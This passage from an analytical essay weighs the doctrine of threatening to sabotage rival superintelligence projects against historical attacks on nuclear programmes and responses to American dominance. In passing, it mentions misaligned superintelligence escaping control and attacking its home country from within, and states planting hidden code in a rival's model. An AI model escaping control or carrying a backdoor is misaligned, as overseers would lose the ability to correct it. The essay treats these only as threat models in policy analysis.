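Abecassis also warns, in an essay for MIRI, that there may be very little time between acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, and a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables a nuclear arsenal. If the red line is the start of a recursion, a rival has to notice and respond almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean a recursion lasting days or weeks, and reply that most projections are of months or years. They add that if those projections prove wrong, inspections could support earlier red lines with more room for error.

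Whether months are enough depends on how quickly governments act. Suppose, for illustration, that spies need two months to confirm a recursion, leaders need one to decide, and a cyber unit needs three to prepare. The response takes six months, which is soon enough if the recursion lasts a year but too late if it lasts ten weeks. Governments could do much of the preparation in advance, though. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, whatever their leaders think about superintelligence. If the attack were ready beforehand, the response would take three months.

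So the reply works if the recursion is moderately fast. But a government cannot know the speed beforehand, and if it fears getting no warning, it has a reason to act before it has any evidence. Arnold describes how this could lead to a situation in which each side suspects it will be attacked as soon as it looks close to success, and so is tempted to attack first, especially if it really is close.

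Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about one another's progress. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, sabotage that slowed a project would also prolong the danger. But her conclusion depends on transparency, and states have little reason to be open about projects that others threaten to sabotage. Miles Brundage argues in the following chapter that speed is the danger, because companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with their competitors.

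### The risk of nuclear escalation

China might detect an American recursion in time and still not dare to interfere. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even hacking an American AI project might therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and firing missiles at it would carry more. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination. If American leaders expected this, they would have no reason to stop the recursion.

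Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. The policy supports their argument about red lines but counts against their argument for sabotage. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it should also discourage them from attacking a power plant that serves an American datacentre, a method Hendrycks had recommended.

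In a March 2025 commentary, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of recklessness by applying the same words to the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence and calling sabotage self-defence. But whether the victim retaliates depends on how it sees the attack, and a government that considers its AI industry legitimate is unlikely to accept that someone bombed it in self-defence.

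The escalation ladder is a better answer. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, although nobody can say in advance exactly where that threshold lies. Threats of covert sabotage are therefore fairly believable, but the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to attacking a whole industry. But a state that only wanted to interrupt one attempt at recursive self-improvement might need to disable just a few very large datacentres, at least while AI development remains as concentrated as Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

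Attacks on a rival's AI industry would be more likely during a war over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Delaney thinks that attacks on American datacentres would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun. Mueller notes that either side might then strike the other's AI industry simply to damage its economy and armed forces. Such an attack would be poor evidence that no state would accept a rival's superintelligence monopoly, because the attacker would already be fighting for other reasons.

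### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that even a determined saboteur could do more than slow a project down. He points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference and could then go back to the last undamaged version. Malware that destroys equipment has limits too. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may vary in type and belong to different operators, who can protect them by switching off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a ruined datacentre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

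Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would take time and effort, and so make it lose ground to rivals. This reply is strongest in the near term, while training still depends on a few enormous sites. Delaney mentions two further possibilities. A state could plant hidden code in a rival's model, or just claim to have done so, so that the rival never trusts the model with military work. It could also explode several nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids over a huge area and could set AI development back by years, but a state that did this would have given up any hope of limiting the conflict.

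Delays can add up. A project that needs two years of work will take three if an attack at the end of each year undoes six months of progress. If such attacks come every six months, it will never finish. The outcome depends on whether the attacker can keep finding ways in faster than the owner can close them.

A single delay might also be enough to prevent a monopoly. If sabotage set American companies back by the length of their lead while Chinese companies kept working, the lead would disappear. But both countries would then be equally close to superintelligence, and either might lose control of it. The objection that sabotage only delays development is therefore much more serious for someone who fears rogue AI than for a Chinese leader who fears American power.

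A state can also protect its datacentres without fortifying them. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, and conceal how far its projects have progressed. A commenter on their essay who defended the doctrine called such a threat "effective hardening" and thought it a plausible but destabilising option. The commenter also suggested that states which preferred mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their chips in a few large sites so that sabotage remained possible. That may be the only lasting answer to dispersal, but deterrence was supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

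### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

These problems all concern whether sabotage would happen and whether it would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different problem in a passage of their commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. In the worked example of a builder and a rival, this is the case where *k*, the builder's extra loss from a failed attempt, is close to zero. Racing is then worthwhile for a builder that prefers a monopoly to parity if it has any chance of success.

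Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the comparison, but argue that threats would still make a determined rival more careful. This concedes a good deal, because the rival would still be racing.

Their choice of red line allows a stronger reply, because they want states to give up only recursion, not all AI. A government that complies keeps its datacentres and researchers, and its companies can go on selling ordinary AI services. If it defies the threat, it could lose much of this as well as the recursion. The RAND analysts' comparison is accurate only if the threat covers all advanced AI, or if the state cares only about superintelligence. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders may also turn down a gamble that will probably fail, even if the prize makes it look worthwhile on average.

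Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also saw that a threat of sabotage might encourage a state to speed up. As Mazarr summarises their reasoning, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack altogether, so the closer it thought it was, the more tempted it would be to hurry.

The doctrine therefore faces a dilemma over what to forbid. If it forbids only a recursion, states give up little by complying, but their rivals get little warning of a violation. Limits on chips or datacentres make violations easier to see and slower to become dangerous, but states must give up so much to comply that the RAND objection becomes strong again.

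### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller asks how a country can keep a rival from attacking its AI. The country can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or give the rival less reason to attack.

Protection includes concealing sites, defending them, hardening them and having spare capacity elsewhere, perhaps in allied countries. Most of it must be paid for in advance, and defending one part of the AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can choose another. Mueller also notes that making failure likely deters an attacker only if the attempt involves substantial resources or risk. A hacker who risks almost nothing can keep trying however poor the odds. He counts striking first at the rival's offensive forces as a form of protection, but warns that it could start a major war.

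Retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States already maintains powerful armed forces. But threatening to destroy a Chinese datacentre for every American one might not work. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one, so the threatened punishment would have to be harsher, which might make it less believable. A government also has to know who attacked it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Detailed plans would stay mostly classified, and a deliberately vaguer public statement would warn adversaries. The agenda describes the lack of such a policy as a significant gap, which suggests that Washington was still far from having agreed rules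 for sabotage in July 2026.

Reassurance might include joint research by American and Chinese companies, or more openness about American intentions. Mueller mentions deliberate vulnerability as an option, citing Hendrycks and colleagues, but doubts that it would be easy to arrange in a large, mostly private AI industry. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. He also warns that foreign governments will pay more attention to a country's actions than to its promises, so racing hard for AGI could undo a great deal of diplomacy.

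A country cannot do all of this at once, because defending its datacentres also removes the vulnerability that might have reassured its rival. Mueller nevertheless thinks that resilience and better ways of tracing attacks would cause little alarm, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues fear that hardening an AI project would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Which view is right probably depends on what a country hardens. A rival could easily see a huge computing complex under a mountain as a bid for superintelligence, but would hardly see backup power for ordinary datacentres that way.

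Mueller thinks states' refusal to accept a rival's monopoly could change. He writes that the United States should want other countries to welcome its leadership in AI, and even an American monopoly on AGI. If Beijing did, he argues, the United States' problem with China would be solved. He admits that this is ambitious at present and thinks reassurance may work better with other countries, but he cautions against assuming that the two governments will always be as hostile as they are now.

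### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which reverses the doctrine's central idea. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities and might cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Because promises alone would not create enough trust, the United States would also need excellent intelligence on foreign AI and on early signs of misuse or loss of control. It would keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. The most important part of the strategy is making AI infrastructure and society more resilient by dispersing and defending datacentres, greatly strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing to run essential services during a disaster.

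Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first. He wants to preserve each side's ability to retaliate, so that no government could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but Hendrycks and Khoja had by then described their doctrine as pre-emption, so it weakens their current argument less.

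The strategy assumes that no state will suddenly acquire a monopoly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and new products factories. On this view, no single advance would let one country dominate the others, and the greater danger is a series of accidents and attacks by terrorists or criminals.

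He acknowledges that an obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything, and that leaders might panic even without one. A recursion that fitted ten years of progress into a single year would severely strain his assumption. Factories and field tests would still slow the leader down, but its rival would have promised not to interfere, and that promise is easiest to keep while the two countries are level and it matters least. Once behind, the rival could only hope that its defences and research were good enough.

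### AGI Rideout

In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller rely less on a forecast of how AI will develop. They start from the danger of an all-out race, in which states expect the first to achieve AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to prepare to get through the transition safely, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

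Rideout would leave American leaders with as many options as possible after the race, and is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It is easier to adopt than an agreement with China because Washington could begin alone, and it doesn't ask American companies to stop anything. The strategy assumes that a country can prepare well enough to survive a rival's lead, at least long enough to respond, but it doesn't assume that a monopoly would be harmless.

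Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest supports that assumption. But defenders may have to counter weapons they have not yet imagined, from an opponent whose research is accelerating. Resilience would also protect less against a misaligned superintelligence than against a hostile government, because an AI that had escaped control might attack its home country from within.

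Jackson (2026), in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to invest in resilience even without a threat from abroad. The value of AI to a country depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. For example, a country that gained 10 from AI and lost 6 to such incidents would end up with 4, while a slower one that gained 7 and lost 1 would end up with 6. This is encouraging for a country that comes second in an ordinary economic race, but less so if the winner can use a brief lead to prevent everyone else from catching up.

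### An agreement to stop earlier

MIRI proposes keeping everyone from getting that close to superintelligence. In its essay, MIRI points out that the worldwide halt Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 assumes governments can monitor AI progress and interrupt it early enough to keep anyone from building systems smarter than people.

Abecassis therefore wants to move the red line back from automated research to the production of advanced chips, or to the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Chip factories and large datacentres are much easier to detect than a company's switch from human to automated research. A state that broke the rules would also take longer to become dangerous, so its rivals would have time to confirm the violation and respond. However, the earlier red line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI for everyone.

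The RAND objection applies here too, since a country that gave up advanced chips would lose a great deal whether it stopped voluntarily or not. Abecassis sees promise in combining threats with inducements, including credible assurances that states would share the benefits of AI, so that countries would lose less by stopping. The inducements would also have to satisfy both China and the United States. He thinks both are unhappy with the present balance of power, since China wants to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and the United States might hope to use AI to protect its values against a rising China.

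The agreement is easiest to justify if, as Yudkowsky argued, nobody could safely hold a monopoly. If governments believe this, an ally content to live under American leadership has as much reason to join as China does, and Washington has a reason to stop even if no one threatens it. Each government would be giving up a monopoly it could not keep, rather than choosing war over a rival's rule as the intolerability premise requires.

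But both governments would have to be convinced. If American leaders came to believe that their companies had learned to control superintelligence, they would see the agreement as an obstacle to winning. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether to believe it too, and whether a controlled American superintelligence was any more acceptable to them than an uncontrolled one.

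## How states have responded to rivals' breakthroughs and dominance in the past

Many governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme, though none has faced that choice over a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and Khoja chose American action against Iran's programme as the closest comparison for their doctrine. If states find a rival's decisive weapon intolerable, the historical record should show frequent attacks on such programmes, even when the risk of war was high. How states acted toward the United States after 1945 and after 1991 also matters, because it was already far ahead in both periods.

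### How often states attack nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) is a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000 by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. They counted attacks that states made on nuclear facilities to delay another country's bomb, and cases where leaders seriously considered an attack but held back. All the targets were countries without nuclear weapons. Each observation was a pair of countries in a single year, so Fuhrmann and Kreps could examine what set these cases apart from the many years in which nobody considered attacking.

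Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes these cases and some later ones. He finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities in such countries more than a dozen times, often hitting the same site repeatedly. The table groups his cases by attacker and target, and adds whether the target has ever had nuclear weapons. It leaves out the dispute over Iran's enrichment plants, which had not yet led to bombing when he wrote.

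| Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | Date | Did it attack? | Has the target ever had nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Allies | Germany | 1942–44 | Yes | No |
| Iran | Iraq | 1980 | Yes | No |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Yes | No |
| Iraq | Iran | From 1984 | Yes | No |
| United States | Iraq | 1991–98 | Yes | No |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Yes | No |
| United States | China | Early 1960s | No | Yes |
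| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No | Yes |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No | Yes |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No | Yes |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No | Yes |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No | Yes |

None of the countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked has ever had nuclear weapons, while all those that escaped attack have had them at some point. This pattern may exaggerate how effective bombing is, because attackers may have picked the programmes that were easiest to stop. Iraq and Syria each depended on one vital facility when Israel struck. Defeat in the Second World War also helped end Germany's programme, and international inspectors dismantled much of Iraq's after 1991.

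More important for the intolerability premise, leaders in seven of the 13 pairings considered an attack but held back, and ended up living with the bomb they had feared. Four of the five attackers were already fighting the target, or had recently done so, for other reasons. Only Israel launched a surprise attack in peacetime.

The best predictors of an attack on a nuclear program were a history of violent conflict between the two countries and a highly authoritarian government in the target country. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. States have objected to particular enemies' bombs, so the record better supports the claim that bitter rivals would refuse to accept a superintelligence monopoly than the claim that every capable state would.

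The finding about authoritarian targets fits poorly with the usual AI scenario, in which China attacks projects in a democracy. But most of the would-be attackers in the table were democracies, and an authoritarian government may judge danger differently.

Fuhrmann thinks leaders also consider whether an attack would work, what they might lose and how other countries would react, but many of these factors were statistically insignificant in the 2010 study. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, takes the research to mean that states which feel threatened enough will accept great risk, and that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter them. This finding is the best statistical support for the premise. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so they could threaten only conventional retaliation, and the finding is little evidence of whether retaliation would deter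 an attack on the United States or China.

### Covert attacks and missing cases

Horschig's own count is broader because it includes assassinations, cyberattacks and other sabotage, as well as operations against countries that already have nuclear weapons. It lists 70 known operations from 1940 to 2023, fewer than one a year. Assassination was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, according to Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (2024). The early 2020s had 15 cases, more than all of the 1980s. The total would be much lower without the attacks attributed to Israel.

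Any such count is partly guesswork. It includes Russian hackers' attempts on American nuclear laboratories in 2022, although nobody outside Russia knows what the hackers were trying to achieve. It must also omit the most successful covert sabotage, since an engineer who blames a broken machine on bad luck doesn't report an attack. It also omits programmes that a country never started because it feared an attack, which would be the clearest successes of deterrence.

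Horschig finds that since 1940 only Israel has explicitly threatened to attack a rival's nuclear programme, apart from empty Egyptian threats in the 1960s meant to make Washington act. American presidents came close when they said that all options were on the table against Iran. States have mostly preferred to sabotage nuclear programmes quietly, whereas MAIM requires rivals to know about the threat in advance.

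Secrecy has helped the attackers avoid consequences. Other countries have rarely done more than condemn these attacks, and Horschig finds that those countries' reaction depends heavily on whether the victim complains. A government that stays silent to hide its weakness, or its own secret programme, makes it easier for the attacker to strike again.

### Why Washington accepted a Chinese bomb

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Another official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an unmarked aeroplane could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

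Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which was falling out with China, would help. When Kennedy raised the matter in Vienna in 1961, Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In May 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, tried again with the Soviet ambassador, who would not discuss it.

The papers in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) include an April 1963 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants, and the Chiefs admitted that none was sure to work. In September, Bundy met Chiang Ching-kuo, the head of Taiwanese intelligence, and they agreed to discuss ways of delaying China's nuclear programme. American officials began to consider a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

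Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, changed the debate by asking what China could do with a bomb. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia. The United States could devastate China, but China could not do the same in return. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to his study, quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson expected China to keep doing what it already did, such as probing its neighbours' borders and supporting revolutionaries.

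He also doubted that an attack would solve the problem. The United States could not be sure of destroying every facility, China could rebuild what it lost, and the political damage would be serious and long-lasting.

Bundy still liked the idea, writing "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But at a meeting on 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, though they remained open to joint action with the Soviets. Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb a month later.

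The test surprised American analysts because the device used enriched uranium, and they had assumed China would use plutonium. They had also misjudged China's progress on the enrichment plant. A strike focused on plutonium production could have started a war without stopping China from building a uranium bomb.

This case counts heavily against a strong version of the premise. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over a hostile country that had no bomb and had lost its main ally's help, yet it chose to let that country build one. But Robert Johnson's argument depended on American retaliation remaining as devastating as before. That condition would not hold if a superintelligence could disarm its owner's rivals, and the same reasoning would then favour an attack.

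The case also shows how misleading the public record can be. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but declassified documents later showed how much planning there had been. Soviet, Chinese and Israeli archives may contain other plans that researchers have been unable to count.

### From intolerable to tolerated

Thirty years later, American leaders faced a similar choice with a much weaker country. William Perry, the secretary of defense during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". That is almost exactly the attitude the premise describes. The two countries instead reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, which lasted only a few years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the United States has lived with a North Korean arsenal ever since.

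Perry may have been sincere. A government can be willing to fight to prevent something and still adapt once it has happened, especially if its enemy has become more dangerous to attack. If the same holds for AI, a rival's project would be in most danger shortly before it succeeded.

In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. India refrained partly because it feared that other countries would condemn it. In a doctoral thesis, Bélanger (2018) treats it as a puzzle that the United States has rarely attacked nuclear facilities to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which it has long described as a threat to its security.

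### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel's conduct fits the premise better than any other country's. In June 1981 its air force destroyed Osiraq, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting the reactor, but Israel did not trust inspections to stop Saddam Hussein from using it to make plutonium. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had waited, Iraq would have built several bombs and "this country and this people would have been lost".

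In 2007 Israel learned that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. He thought the American air force could easily bomb the reactor, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed it that September. Of the two close allies, only the one the reactor directly threatened was willing to attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders protested.

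The attacker had unusual advantages in both raids. Each target was a single building that had not begun to operate, and neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI project might be as vulnerable if it depended on one datacentre, but its owner would probably be far better armed than Iraq or Syria was.

Scholars still disagree about how much the Osiraq raid achieved. Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret, and when the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know where they were or that they existed. Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime modestly delayed the target's programme, while wartime raids often missed or lacked good intelligence.

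Attacks on nuclear programs worked best when they came long before the target was close to a bomb. This is a problem for a doctrine whose red line is the start of an intelligence recursion, because the project may be nearly finished by then. An earlier attack might work better, but it would rest on weaker evidence and be harder to justify.

### Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Stuxnet worm as their model for covert sabotage. It changed the speed of Iran's enrichment centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran did not go to war over the worm after it became public in 2010, which supports the claim that states can damage a rival's most sensitive projects without starting a war.

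But Stuxnet did not stop Iran's nuclear programme or frighten Iran into abandoning it. Horschig writes that cyberattacks may delay a nuclear programme but rarely end it, and that Stuxnet encouraged Iran to press on. Iran kept enriching uranium even though Israel's alleged campaign also included explosions, drone strikes and the killing of several nuclear scientists, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior figure in the programme, in 2020. If years of actual sabotage did not deter a fairly weak state, the threat of sabotage may do little to deter a strong one.

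On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's declared enrichment plants, according to a Reuters report published by Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started, and IAEA inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

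The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran's key sites were badly damaged but that it might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. In October, the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities but was still worried about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

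These campaigns are good evidence that some states will go to war more than once to keep an enemy from getting a decisive weapon. They also show that bombing can keep industrial sites out of action for more than a year. But the attackers lost information as a result. Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's uranium stockpile.

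An AI project would probably recover more easily from a similar attack. Rebuilding a datacentre is expensive, but its owner can store copies of a model elsewhere, and the copies are much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. A rival that destroyed the datacentre might know less than before about how close the project was to success.

### Attacks on uncertain evidence

Poor information can also cause a preventive war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that may invest in a large, rapid increase in its military power and a rival that may attack to stop it. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. If the state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to surprise its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

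Suppose a hidden weapon would be five times as bad for a state as a preventive war, so that an attack is justified whenever the chance that a country is hiding one exceeds 20%. If the state attacks countries that each have a 25% chance of hiding a weapon, about three-quarters of its wars will be against countries that have none. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

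The model partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, since it produces the standoff they want if states can see what their rivals are doing. But it also implies that a state may attack both because it finds a known project intolerable and because it cannot see what a rival is doing. The loss of inspectors in Iran has made this second kind of war more likely there, and AI research is harder to inspect than uranium.

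### Whether anyone has attacked a nuclear-armed great power

The states most likely to face each other in an AI race already have nuclear weapons, and the historical record has the least evidence about attacks on such states. Fuhrmann mentions that some prominent Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States did not attack. Fuhrmann also mentions that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but it did not carry out a strike.

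Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, long after Israel had acquired nuclear weapons. The missiles landed nowhere near the reactor, and Iraq was already under attack from an American-led coalition. No state is known to have bombed or fired missiles at a nuclear-armed great power to stop its weapons programme.

There is some precedent for covert interference. The United States has allegedly sabotaged North Korean missile tests, and Russian hackers have repeatedly targeted American nuclear facilities. Horschig could not tell whether the hackers meant to hinder American weapons work or to prepare to disrupt infrastructure in a war. Even so, these cases make it easier to believe that China or the United States would hack a rival's AI project than bomb one.

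*Unfair fights*, a study of emerging nuclear programmes and preventive conflict, finds that conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power between the two states is large. Most would-be attackers in Fuhrmann's survey were trying to stop a weaker enemy from catching up, and many of them already had nuclear weapons. In an AI race, the state with most reason to fear a monopoly would be the one that had fallen behind, and it would have to attack a stronger opponent.

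The Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway are a closer example of sabotage between competitors, because Germany and the Allies were both trying to build a bomb. A commando raid failed in 1942. Bombing in November 1943 delayed production by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment to Germany. The Allies found a German bomb intolerable, but they were already fighting a total war, so sabotage added almost no risk.

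### American nuclear superiority after 1945

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union had no practical way to attack American bomb factories, but it did not submit. It spied on American research, built its own bomb and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States did not deliver the ultimatum that Russell wanted. Britain had little to fear from an American monopoly but still built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

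The United States kept a huge nuclear lead even after losing its monopoly. In 1961, American intelligence could find only four operational Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site and on low alert (The American Prospect, 1994). The United States had 185 such missiles and more than 3,400 nuclear bombs it could deliver. The Soviet Union responded by building up its forces over the following decade.

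Soviet leaders resisted American superiority and spent heavily to end it, but they did not start a war to do so. Their large army could still threaten Western Europe, which gave them some protection while they caught up. Fuhrmann argues that nuclear weapons have been poor tools for blackmail. In a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, he and Todd Sechser found that threats from countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from countries without them.

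### American dominance after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no equal. Many balance-of-power scholars expected other states to build up their armies or form alliances against it because, in their view, no government can be sure that a dominant state that seems friendly now will stay that way. Christopher Layne (1993) argued in *The Unipolar Illusion* that new great powers would rise and end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, also expected a new balance to form but was less willing to say when.

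William Wohlforth (1999) disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. He argued that the United States had a larger lead than any great power of the previous two centuries, and that it led in economic, military and technological strength at once. Earlier leaders had usually been strong in some of these and weak in others, which gave challengers hope. He thought other major powers would avoid a costly rivalry they had no realistic chance of winning, and that the peace would last for decades.

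Geography supported his argument. The United States is an ocean away from the other great powers, while Russia, China, Japan and India are close to one another. If one of them armed itself heavily enough to challenge the United States, its neighbours would feel threatened first and might turn to the Americans for help.

Organising resistance is also hard. Suppose the leader has 50 units of strength and five potential challengers have 10 each. All five must join a coalition to match the leader, so it falls short if even one stays out. Yet each has a reason to leave the burden to the others.

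Stephen Walt offered another explanation, based on his theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, which they judge by a state's power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. After 1991 the United States was immensely powerful, but it was distant from most other major states and few expected it to conquer them, so a weaker neighbor could seem much more dangerous.

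Both accounts fit the first years after the Cold War better than the prediction of rapid balancing. The European powers and Japan kept their alliances with Washington, and no rival coalition formed. Layne and Waltz's prediction fits better over a longer period, since China has greatly expanded its armed forces and drawn closer to Russia. But even they expected rivals to arm and form alliances, which is much less than the intolerability premise requires.

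Superintelligence could remove some of the reasons for this tolerance. In Wohlforth's account, challengers would have had to match the whole of American power, but a state could sabotage a datacentre with only a capable hacking unit and no coalition. States would be less reassured by their distance from the leader if its AI could attack anywhere at once. An AI that could defeat nuclear forces would also remove the protection those forces gave Russia and China throughout the period. By Walt's reasoning, allies that trusted the leader's intentions might still feel safe.

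American dominance also followed from the collapse of the Soviet Union, not from a project that a rival could have destroyed in time. Rivals' acceptance of it is therefore better evidence of how they would treat an established monopoly than of whether they would attack a project about to create one. The Soviet Union itself let its position crumble between 1989 and 1991 without using its enormous nuclear arsenal to save it.

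### No past lead was permanent

States that tolerated American superiority could expect it to end. Even Russell expected other countries to learn to make the bomb. After 1991, Chinese leaders could hope that economic growth would close the gap within a few decades, and a preventive war would have put that growth at risk.

Whether a state should go to war over a rival's lead depends heavily on how long it expects the lead to last. Suppose inferiority does a state one unit of harm a year, a war does 20 units, and the state gives future years the same weight as the present. It should wait out a lead that it expects to last ten years, but fight if it expects the lead to last 50 years and a war would certainly end it. A permanent lead would justify almost any war that the state could survive, provided the war had a reasonable chance of preventing the lead.

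No case from the nuclear age shows how a great power would act if it believed another's breakthrough would mean its own final defeat. Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin came closest to believing this about a rival, and he bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Chinese leaders who feared a permanent American monopoly on superintelligence would have to choose between accepting it and attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

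## How players behave in exercises about a race to advanced AI

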